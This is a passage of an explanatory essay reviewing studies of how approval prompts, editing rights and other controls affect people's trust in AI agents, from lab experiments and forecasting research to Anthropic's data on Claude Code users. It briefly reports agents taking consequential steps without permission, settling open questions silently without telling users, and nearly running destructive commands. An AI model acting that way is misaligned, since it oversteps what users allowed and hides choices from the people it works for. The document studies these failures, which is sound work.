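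All participants in the Apple study worked for Apple, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought their coworkers would approve of. The study was also exploratory, so it shows the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

### Choices the agent makes silently

Sometimes an agent stays within its instructions but settles a question the user left open. The Apple researchers also staged this by having participants ask for a trip to Springfield, a name shared by several American towns, or for information about Apple TV, the name of more than one product.

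Participants disagreed. One expected the agent to behave like a personal assistant, who would know which city the boss was in and choose accordingly. Another objected that it might send a shopper to the wrong product without the shopper learning that there was another. A third said the agent should stop, list the options and ask.

Users' reactions depended heavily on how much the possible outcomes differed. One participant disliked an assumption that led to a completely different product but didn't mind one where the alternatives were similar. People who hadn't decided what they wanted had more reason to object, because the agent's guess could remove options they hadn't considered.

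A landlord might offer to renew a tenant's lease "with or without the parking space", and the tenant might tell her agent to accept. The agent might assume, without asking, that she wants to keep the space because she has it now. She may never think about it if she still owns a car, but if she sold the car last month, she will pay for a year of parking she doesn't need.

This differs from delegation regret, in which the user knows what the agent did. The tenant doesn't know about the assumption, so she can't regret it, and she may sign the lease believing that she made every decision in it. An approval prompt would help only if it mentioned the parking space.

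Some participants didn't need the agent to stop, as long as it told them about any changes. One suggested that when it departed from an agreed plan, it could point this out at the time or add a note at the end, such as "FYI I changed this thing". A note at the end would be early enough to be useful in a search for holiday homes, but not with the lease, which would already have been accepted.

### Whether experience softens the reaction

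The students were new to agents, so their objections might fade with use. But Pochampally and colleagues argue that the reaction would be even stronger with real accounts and less technical users, since the students were comfortable with technology and knew that the email went to a test account.

The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* gives some reason to doubt this. 73 frequent users of agents read short descriptions of ways an agent can fail and rated how serious each was from 1 to 5. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also found the failure easier to notice and were more willing to delegate again. The students had experienced an unreviewed email only in a simulation, so they may have been imagining consequences that rarely follow.

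But this result is an average over 23 kinds of failure, including flattery and wasted computing time, and may not hold when an agent acts without permission. The survey also recruited only people who still use agents regularly, so it would have excluded anyone who gave up on them after, for example, an agent sent the wrong message to an employer.

These experienced users rated needless requests for permission an average of only 1.93 for seriousness, one of the lowest scores of all, but placed consequential actions without permission among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. Reddit users also complained more often about agents acting without permission. Of the 6,623 failures they described, 4.2% involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 1.2% involved one asking needlessly.

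The Reddit figures don't measure how much people mind each mistake, because people post about dramatic failures more readily than about small annoyances, and agents may ask too little more often than they ask too much. The seriousness ratings are better evidence, but they apply to single incidents, and a request that seems harmless in a short description may be much harder to bear when it is the fortieth that day.

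## Whether more control makes people trust a tool more

The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study trusted OpenClaw least on the task where it sent an email without showing it to them. None of them used an agent that asked first, so the study can't show whether they would have trusted one more. To find out, researchers have to give people different amounts of control over the same tool, as three recent experiments with AI agents did. In those experiments, extra control affected trust much less than the students' complaints might suggest.

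### Three ways control could affect trust

Having more control over a tool might make people trust it more. If a tenant can correct the letters an agent writes to her landlord, she can watch it follow her corrections and learn what it does well. She should then trust the agent more than a tenant who can't correct it would, partly because she feels in control.

Control might also replace trust. If the tenant reads every letter before it goes out, a bad draft can do little harm, so she can use the agent without trusting it. More control should then make her more willing to use the agent without changing her opinion of it. The association between trust and delegation that *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found should also be weaker when people can veto what the agent does.

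Having to intervene might instead lower trust, because it suggests that the tool is unreliable. Each request for approval could remind the tenant that the agent may get something wrong, and each mistake she corrects would confirm it. If so, trust should fall most among people who have to intervene often.

| Possible effect of more control | Trust | Perceived reliability | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
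| It raises trust | Higher | Probably higher | Higher |
| It replaces trust | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher |
| Having to intervene signals unreliability | Lower | Lower | Lower, unless being able to fix mistakes makes up for it |

A trust rating can stay the same for different reasons. Suppose the tenant's trust rises by 0.4 points when she sees the agent follow her corrections and falls by 0.4 when she finds mistakes. Her rating would stay the same, just as it would if control had replaced trust. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to measure how reliable people think the tool is, how much control they feel they have and whether they would use it. Each of the three experiments measured only some of these.

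### Editing an agent's plans and actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old language model at the time. It first wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action such as a payment. The tasks were simulated, so no money moved.

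The researchers independently varied control over the plan and control over the actions, creating four groups. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could approve each action, send it back with comments or replace it with their own choice, while others only saw the results. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did.

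At the end, participants completed a questionnaire with four trust scores, including one for the agent's reliability and one for overall trust in it, which averaged 3.52 out of 5. Neither kind of control detectably changed any of the scores, although the sample was only large enough to reveal a moderate effect. People's general inclination to trust automated systems was much more closely associated with their trust in this agent (a correlation of 0.70), though both scores came from the same questionnaire.

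He and colleagues also examined trust calibration. During each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted a "yes" as calibrated if the plan had no flaws, and a "no" if it had any. In every group, about 50% of the answers were calibrated, which is the rate expected from random guessing.

Participants did so badly because they trusted almost every plan. Three of the six plans were flawed, and among people who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each one. The plans looked right because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the task required.

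However, this measure is unfair to some participants. The credit card plan had a flaw, but when the agent worked entirely by itself, it still got the right result 78% of the time. Someone who trusted the plan was probably right about the outcome, yet the researchers counted the answer as miscalibrated. The plan for Japan was flawless, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't meet the requirements. A separate question about the execution avoids this problem, because He and colleagues compared the answers with what happened. On that question, about 65% of answers were calibrated in each of the four groups, so control didn't help people tell good work from bad.

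In the alarm task, control over the plan made calibration worse. People who had to accept the plan gave calibrated answers about 96% of the time, compared with 85% for people who could edit it. The original plan was perfect, so some participants probably damaged it and then trusted their own version.

Control also had mixed effects on performance. The table shows how often each task ended correctly for people with no control and for people who controlled both the plan and the actions.

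| Task | No control | Control over plan and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 56% |

People improved the result when the agent had made a mistake they could fix. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so it always missed one unless someone split the step. Most people didn't notice, so the success rate rose only to 13%. When the agent was already doing well, as in the alarm task, people were more likely to spoil its work than to improve it. Many of the differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest differences are that editing plans helped in the currency task and hurt in the alarm task, and that controlling actions helped in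 the trip task.

Control also took effort. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and one participant thought nobody needed to see the entire plan "as long as the job gets done". People were less confident about the plan if they could edit it, and less confident about the execution if they took part in it. They may have doubted their own edits, or intervening may have made the agent seem unreliable, although their ratings of its reliability didn't fall.

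The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that control raises trust. It doesn't show that control replaced trust, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would use the agent. They also didn't ask whether participants felt in control, so the experiment tests only the effect of actual control.

### Confirming a business trip

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested something closer to an ordinary approval prompt. The sample was 451 employed adults in Germany according to the abstract, but 462 in the analysis. Participants played an employee called Anna Schneider and asked a chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had the necessary details. The other showed participants the details and waited for their confirmation before filing. The researchers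 invited people at random to use one version or the other.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, transparency, usefulness and ease of use, and their own autonomy while using it. None of the five ratings differed reliably between the versions. The p-values for trust and perceived autonomy, corrected for the number of comparisons, were both 1.000, the highest possible value.

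Only a test of all five ratings together found a difference, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Such a test can detect several small differences that don't show up in any single rating. Confirmation might, for example, make a chatbot seem slightly more transparent and slightly less useful. But Hennekeuser and colleagues don't report average ratings for the two versions, so it isn't clear whether people who had to confirm the request had a better or worse impression. The effect was also small. The version people used, their age and gender, and the combinations of these together explained only 3.5% of the variation in the ratings.

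Hennekeuser and colleagues conclude that the choice between automatic and confirmed actions shapes the whole experience, but a borderline result with no known direction is weak support for such a broad claim. They also recommend confirmation for high-stakes actions such as money transfers. This may be sensible, but their experiment offers little evidence for it because it involved an imaginary trip.

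The confirmation step didn't make people feel more autonomous, possibly because of how the questions were worded. One question, for example, was whether participants felt they "could decide how to complete the tasks". Both groups were told which trip to request, and a final yes or no didn't change that.

Participants also had little reason to object to the automatic version, because they wanted to file a travel request and the chatbot filed the one they had described. A confirmation step may matter more when the agent has made choices that the person doesn't yet know about, as with OpenClaw's email.

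The confirmation step didn't measurably make people feel more in control, so the experiment is a poor test of whether that feeling raises trust. It is more useful to a designer who wants to know what a single prompt does in a routine task. The prompt didn't measurably raise or lower trust, so asking for confirmation once doesn't seem to make an agent look unreliable.

### Asking every time, sometimes or never

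A tool can ask for approval of some actions and not others. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that always asked for permission with one that asked only at sensitive moments and one that never asked. The agent joined a text chat on behalf of each of 450 Americans, discussing either the week's work with two simulated colleagues or a family trip with two simulated relatives. Before the chat, each participant supplied three facts the agent could share and three real secrets they didn't want the others to know.

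In one version, participants approved or edited every message before the agent sent it. In another, the agent waited for approval only if a detector found something private. In a third, participants could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent had all of the participant's information, all but the secrets, or none. This made nine combinations, with 50 people in each.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The table shows the trust rating the researchers' regression model predicts for a man without a bachelor's degree who is average on the other measures.

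| What the agent knew | Asked every time | Asked about private details | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the secrets | 4.57 | 5.06 | 4.48 |
| Everything except the secrets | 5.45 | 5.22 | 5.43 |
| Nothing about the person | 5.53 | 5.43 | 5.22 |

The model starts from 4.565, for an agent that knew the secrets and asked every time. Keeping the secrets from the agent adds 0.880, and asking only about private details adds 0.490. But the two benefits overlap, so an agent with both features loses 0.720:

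4.565 + 0.880 + 0.490 − 0.720 = 5.215

Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust between the agent that always asked and the agent that never did. If control simply raised trust, trust should have differed most between these two.

Asking for approval only at sensitive moments raised trust by about half a point compared with asking every time, but only when the agent knew people's secrets. Even with selective asking, people trusted an agent that knew their secrets less than any of the agents that didn't, so keeping the secrets from it raised trust more than any arrangement of approvals did.

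Surprisingly, people trusted the agent more when they approved fewer of its messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and burdens them with responsibility, but the agent wrote only five messages for each person, which hardly seems enough to tire anyone. Perhaps an agent that stopped only at private details seemed able to recognize them, while one that asked every time presented drafts containing private details as if they were ready to send. This can't be the full explanation either, because all versions of the chat warned participants when the detector found something.

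Selective asking also made people feel more in control, even though they had less actual control. When the agent had access to their secrets, people who were asked selectively rated their control 0.48 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale than people who approved everything. In a second model, each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 more points of trust. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.20, so the feeling of control could account for about two-fifths of the half-point gain in trust.

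This correlation between feeling in control and trusting the agent supports the idea that more control raises trust, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers randomly assigned the version of the agent, not the feeling of control, so people who liked the agent may have rated both highly. Another result counts against the idea. Participants were most likely to feel in control (86%) when they approved every message and the agent didn't know their secrets, but this group didn't trust the agent reliably more than people who could only watch.

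The extra trust did not come with better protection. All 150 people whose agent had their secrets were shown at least one of them in its messages, but only 63% noticed. Of the 50 people who approved every message, 30 noticed a secret and removed at least one, compared with 28 of the 50 whose agent asked for approval selectively. The trust might still be justified if an agent that asks at the right moments saves people work without adding risk, but the participants could not have known this, since many missed the leaks.

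The detector also worked better in the experiment than it would elsewhere, because the researchers replaced 14 people for whom it had raised only false alarms or had missed secrets without catching any. Customers of a real product would experience such failures, so selective asking might raise their trust less or even lower it.

People's willingness to use the agent didn't differ reliably between the three approval arrangements, although Zhang and colleagues report support for their prediction that people would be most willing to use the agent that asked selectively. If control replaced trust, people who could approve every message should have been more willing to use the agent than people who could only watch, but they weren't. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that control can raise trust if the agent offers it when something is at risk.

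### Surveys of people who feel in control

Surveys can measure how in control people feel when using tools they have chosen themselves, though they yield only correlations.

Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who had used AI to develop software in the previous six months but weren't professional developers. Their questions about what they call a sense of agency mainly measure perceived control. They asked whether people felt free to interrupt the agent, could easily change parts of its output and could steer the final result.

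The researchers tested whether people who feel more in control consider the agent more reliable and therefore trust it more. They used standardised estimates, which make different measures comparable. An estimate of 0.5 means people who score one standard deviation higher on one measure tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the other, if the other variables in the model stay the same.

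| What people reported | Association with perceived reliability | Indirect association with trust, through reliability |
|---|---|---|
| They could understand the agent's reasoning | 0.601 | 0.431 |
| The agent followed their intentions | 0.476 | 0.341 |
| They could intervene and steer | 0.091 | 0.066 |

The indirect association between perceived control and trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). This matters little because the estimate is small, less than a sixth of the estimate for understanding the agent's reasoning.

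People who felt more in control trusted the agent somewhat more, with a simple correlation of 0.232. But perceived control had almost no correlation with perceived reliability (0.006). If some people gave high ratings to everything, that should have raised both correlations, so perceived control and trust may be connected in some other way. Gong and Gong's model had no direct path between the two, so it can't show what the connection is.

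The trust questions may have partly measured reliance. One asked whether people tended to rely on the agent's recommendations when unsure of the outcome. Someone who can interrupt the agent and repair its code risks less by relying on it, however accurate she thinks it is.

Gong and Gong offer a similar explanation. People with more control may expect the task to succeed because they can correct the agent, not because the agent is good at it. They also suggest that frequent corrections may remind people that the agent needs supervision. Their results fit the first suggestion better, and so weakly favour the idea that control replaces trust. People who felt more in control didn't rate the agent as less reliable, as they might have if corrections made it seem unreliable. But the survey questions were about whether people could intervene, not how often they had to.

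The survey may also understate the importance of control because Gong and Gong counted obedience separately, as following the user's intentions, which had a strong association with reliability. An agent that keeps to the constraints in a person's instructions is under that person's control in an important sense, even if they never interrupt it. Yang and colleagues' result for the robot that users had taught also supports this view. People who get what they asked for may not care much about being able to pause the agent.

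Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. They distinguish control over the experience of using AI from control over what a person achieves with it. People who felt more able to shape a language model's outputs also felt more in control of their experience and said AI had made them more capable. Control may help people get more out of AI, or skilled users may both steer it better and get more from it.

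In either case, feeling more capable is different from trusting the tool. A programmer may get twice as much done with an agent and still check every line because she doesn't trust it. The finding by Iyer and colleagues is therefore compatible with all three possible effects of control. *Perceived control and immersion in AI chatbot interaction* (Wang, Li and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 338 chatbot users, links perceived control to how absorbed people are in a conversation, which is also compatible with all three.

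### Trust, satisfaction and use

A company may add approval prompts to win trust, please its customers or get them to use the product more, but it might achieve one of these without the others. In He and colleagues' experiment, more than 80% of the participants' comments about the agent were positive although only 52% of the tasks ended correctly, which suggests that satisfied users can be wrong about how well an agent works.

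Trust and willingness to use an agent can also diverge, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when the agent asked selectively. In that experiment, each extra point of perceived usefulness was associated with 1.29 more points of willingness, compared with 0.44 for each point of perceived control. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an agent could easily lose customers if giving them more control makes it less useful.

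He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. This finding is at least as consistent with control replacing trust as with control building it. People may use the algorithm because they can fix its mistakes, even if they think no better of it than before.

The experiments give better evidence against a general rise in trust with more control than for either alternative. Participants used their agents only briefly, on imaginary tasks or in simulated conversations, so they had little at stake and little time to change their minds. People might come to trust an agent that has asked for their approval for months and never needed correcting, but none of these studies could have detected that.

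A better test would use an agent that makes no mistakes, so that nobody loses trust by discovering one. Some tenants would be unable to stop the letters it sends, some would have ten minutes to cancel each letter, and others would have to approve each one. If tenants with a cancel button trusted the agent more than those with no control, control would have raised trust. If tenants who had to approve every letter trusted it less than those with the button, the approval requests would have made it seem unreliable. After a month, all the tenants would choose whether to keep using the agent. If the cancel button persuaded more of them to keep it without raising their trust, they would be relying on their ability to cancel letters instead of on trust in the agent.

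## How little control is enough to feel in control

A tenant might keep using an agent because it has a cancel button, even if the button doesn't make her trust the agent more. In forecasting experiments, much weaker forms of control than a cancel button made people more willing to use an algorithm. In other experiments, people had controls that did nothing, and the results were less consistent.

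### Changing a forecast by two points

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for ways to get people to use statistical models that forecast better than they do. In 2015 the same researchers had found that most people would let an algorithm forecast for them if they knew nothing about its record. People who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to prefer a human forecaster, even one they had watched do worse. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

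In the first of the new experiments, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate how the student had ranked on a maths test. They answered in percentiles, so a student at the 60th percentile had done better than 60% of the others. A model also made estimates from the same nine facts, and participants learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most of them had to choose between the model's estimates and their own, and they could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and smaller payments.

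| Experiment | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | Change each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Change each one by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Change each one by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Change each one by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

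Another laboratory group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They never had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, so the group isn't in the table.

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. A change of 2 percentiles can't much improve a forecast that typically misses by 17.5, and people didn't even use their full allowance. On average, they changed forecasts by 5.0 percentiles when allowed 10 and by 1.3 when allowed 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result rather than as much as possible. They didn't test limits below 2 percentiles and acknowledge that fewer people might have chosen the model with a limit of 1.

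Participants did not find the larger allowance noticeably more attractive than the smaller one. They should have if they preferred an adjustable model simply because they could change its forecasts or leave them alone.

Many researchers think that a wish for control contributes to algorithm aversion. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among its causes, and a review cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) includes a lack of perceived control among five. However, Dietvorst and colleagues recorded what people chose and how satisfied they were, not whether they felt in control. They also found that the preference for forecasts people can adjust isn't specific to algorithms. In another experiment, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who would use an algorithm's forecasts from 46%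 to 69%, and the share who would use another participant's from 21% to 41%. People may dislike committing themselves to any judgement they can't change.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

In both experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts ended up more accurate than people who couldn't. A third experiment, with 818 people, helps to explain why. After a first round of ten forecasts, participants chose a method for a second round. The average errors in that round were:

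- 17.9 percentiles for people who changed the model's forecasts by at most 10
- 18.2 for people who left the model's forecasts alone
- 20.3 for people who changed the model's forecasts freely
- 24.5 for people who relied on their own forecasts

People chose their own method, so some of these differences may reflect skill. But the researchers randomly decided whether to offer each person limited or unrestricted changes, and those offered limited changes were more accurate.

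A rough calculation combines these errors with the choices from the laboratory. If 32% of people use the model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is

0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5

If 76% use a model they can change slightly, it is

0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5

People's changes hardly improved the model. Nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have trusted their own judgement. The changes could have raised the model's error to almost 22 percentiles before the group as a whole was worse off.

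This benefit depends on people being free to reject the model. In the first round of the third experiment nobody could reject it, and people who changed its forecasts freely did slightly worse than people who had to accept them. An employer who can require staff to use a good model therefore has no reason to expect better forecasts from letting staff change its output, although the staff may be happier. Participants who could make changes were more satisfied than those who couldn't, and those limited to changes of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

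The third experiment also provides some evidence that control raises trust, an effect the experiments with AI agents mostly failed to find. Of the people who could change the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But people who couldn't make changes only watched the model's forecasts, so they never found out how hard the task was. Those who could may have come to think less of their own forecasting, rather than more of the model.

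*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the central test with 180 people. Of these, 73.9% chose to use the model when they could adjust its answer, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made little difference (63.9% against 60.2%), although the researchers had expected it to help.

Algorithm aversion is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the 2015 result, in which people turned against the algorithm only after seeing it fail. The 2019 finding may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues' participants were no more willing to use a chat agent when they could approve its messages. The forecasters, by contrast, knew from the start that the model would often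 be wrong, and they could do the job themselves instead.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

The forecasters had a little real control, but the people studied in Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) had none. Langer defined the illusion as a higher expectation of personal success than the odds justify. She predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice, familiarity, competition and active involvement, would make people overconfident in games of chance.

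Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe a study by Langer in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven workers chose their ticket and 26 were handed one. Just before the draw, Langer asked them what price they would accept to sell it back. The average was $8.67 among those who had chosen their ticket and $1.96 among the others.

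In the other study, some people learned their ticket's three numbers over successive days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident of winning.

People may ask a high price for a lottery ticket because they like the player on the card, or dread selling it and then seeing it win, and not because they think it's more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) therefore measured people's expectations more directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, people who chose their own lottery numbers or chocolates didn't expect a better result than people who received them at random. In one of these, the choosers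 rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others rated theirs at 5.45.

In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on one of six numbers. When every number had the same 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, people who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. So choice raised bets only when it gave people real control.

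In four later experiments, people guessed which box held a prize, and those who chose a box thought it slightly more likely to hold it. But this came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier and picked those. Klusowski and colleagues also let 152 people either choose among identical-looking chocolates or receive one at random, and 69% took the random one. Many people apparently don't want a choice when they have no basis for making it.

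Other results are mixed. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article whose four attempts to replicate Langer's and related findings all failed. But *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that having a choice made people feel luckier and more likely to win. The much larger set of experiments is better evidence, and it counts against choice as a cause of the illusion. Those experiments didn't test active involvement, which Langer varied by revealing the numbers over several days. Clark and Wohl add that real lottery players often pick birthdays or other special numbers, so choosing may let them act on magical beliefs they already hold.

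### A slider that shuffled the posts

Software settings are more like AI agents than lottery tickets are. In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues studied social media settings in a paper with the same title as Langer's, *The Illusion of Control*. They interviewed people and ran an online experiment with a Twitter feed that had a "popularity" slider. For some participants, the slider put the posts in random order.

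People were more satisfied with the feed when it had a slider, whether or not the slider worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale. Many participants also believed it worked. When the posts didn't match the setting, they explained why the posts fit after all, or took responsibility for the mismatch.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). In their main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with either no setting, a working slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

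This time the largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, roughly an eighth of the earlier effect. Only 28% of the people with the shuffling slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The working slider did no better, although the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two sliders. Seeing a slider without using it didn't help, and neither did pressing the swap button. Hsu and colleagues think users' expectations were responsible, since people who expect a setting to improve the feed may notice the posts that fit that expectation.

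They also suggest why the first experiment found so much more. Its feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones even when the setting didn't affect which posts were chosen. The 2018 slider may therefore have been useful for finding new posts, but mislabelled. In the 2025 version, anyone could find more posts by scrolling.

### Knowing how much you can change

Neither a two-percentile adjustment nor a shuffling slider gives people much power. But Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the exact limit on the adjustment and made them type it out, whereas the slider's label was false.

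An AI agent could offer the tenant either kind of control. One agent might let her raise or lower its counter-offer to the landlord by $10 and tell her that she can change nothing else. Another might show a Cancel button that hides the letter from her screen but still sends it. If the agent is about to accept a rent that is $100 too high, neither control will fix the mistake. A tenant who presses the false Cancel button stops worrying, whereas one with the $10 limit knows the mistake is still there and can look for another way to stop the letter, such as disconnecting the agent from her mailbox.

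Even honest limited control helps people only if the tool does the job better than they would. The forecasters benefited because the model was more accurate than they were. If an agent negotiates worse than the tenant would, and a small adjustment persuades her to use it, she will be worse off. Langer's ticket holders also made themselves worse off when they kept a ticket with poorer odds.

### Whether designers may supply the feeling alone

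Some designers argue that the feeling of control is worth providing even when people have no actual control. *Your World is Full of Placebo Buttons (and That's a Good Thing)*, a blog post, describes an office worker who complained about the temperature until a technician gave her a dummy thermostat. A small pump made it hiss when she used it, and she never complained again. The post also cites a 2003 web survey in which 72% of heating and cooling professionals admitted to having installed dummy thermostats. This suggests that the practice is common, but it doesn't show that it makes people comfortable.

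Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can trigger severe anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas suffered less panic and anxiety, although the dial did nothing. In other research, false beliefs about control improved the well-being of people who had lost control through illness, grief or old age.

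An empty control is therefore easiest to justify when it calms people who could do nothing useful with a real one, or gets them to use a tool that helps them, and when they would approve if they knew it was empty. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a platform that detects someone scrolling through distressing posts for hours and falsely tells her there is nothing new. They think deceptive social media settings are rarely ethical, but that she might endorse this one.

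The claim about helpful tools is the weakest part of the argument. Dietvorst and colleagues got people to use a better tool by giving them real control, and limiting that control to 10 percentiles reduced accuracy very little. A designer who can do the same doesn't need a fake control. Fake controls also don't reliably make people feel in control, since only about one in eight people who used the shuffling slider in 2025 felt that way.

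The objection that an empty control deceives people is mainly moral, and it would stand even if everyone felt better, because they never agreed to be deceived. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit giving patients placebos without their informed consent. Surveys can show whether people would consent. Hsu and colleagues cite one from 2013 in which 76% found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, and about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. Few software companies could honestly claim such certainty, and they often profit from the deception. Facebook let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with apps their friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

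Another objection is that people will blame themselves when an empty control fails. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings support this directly. A tenant whose Cancel button does nothing may conclude that she pressed it too late, apologise to the landlord and never report the fault. People also took responsibility when a working slider disappointed them, and sometimes they may have been right to, but they are always wrong to blame themselves when the control is empty. Whether a company may let them keep believing they are at fault is a moral question, and the answer matters more when the mistake costs a year's rent than when it spoils a minute of browsing.

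The last objection is that people who feel in control become less careful. The evidence for this is indirect. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023) reports that people took more risks when they expected a sham device to improve their thinking. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people with finer control over their personal information chose to share more of it. Slot machines with a button to stop the reels give gamblers a strong feeling of agency after a win, although the machine determines the result before they press it. People with gambling problems are also more likely to believe they have control they don't have, but this doesn't show whether the belief or the problem came first.

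None of these studies measured whether people check a tool's work less closely when they have a control that does nothing. A control that works might make them careless too. A tenant who has ten minutes to cancel any letter the tool sends for her may skim the draft, but she can still stop the letter if she remembers in that time that the rent in it was wrong.

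## How users approve and interrupt agents in practice

Companies that make AI agents can record how people supervise them, which polls and short experiments can't capture. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Its product Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which stops the agent from asking, in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

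Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

### From approving to monitoring

According to Anthropic, people change how they supervise an agent as they get to know it. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a user might at first approve every mailbox search her agent makes, then after a few months let it search freely and press Stop if she sees it open her bank statements.

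Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the reason people gave. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing damage wasn't among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. Developers gave similar reasons in a survey of 203 users of coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

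Users therefore seem to interrupt mainly to steer the agent. Interruptions are good evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but weaker evidence that they would stop a harmful command in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder in much less time than that.

The rise in auto-approval could also occur without anyone changing their habits, because people who dislike the agent leave. Suppose 100 people try it, and 20 of them always use auto-approval while 80 never do. If all 20 of the first group stay but only 30 of the second do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%:

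20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.40

The same could be true of interruptions. Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so they were not typical users.

The default settings probably contributed too. Everyone started with approval prompts, and people who would have preferred auto-approval from the start first had to learn it existed. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

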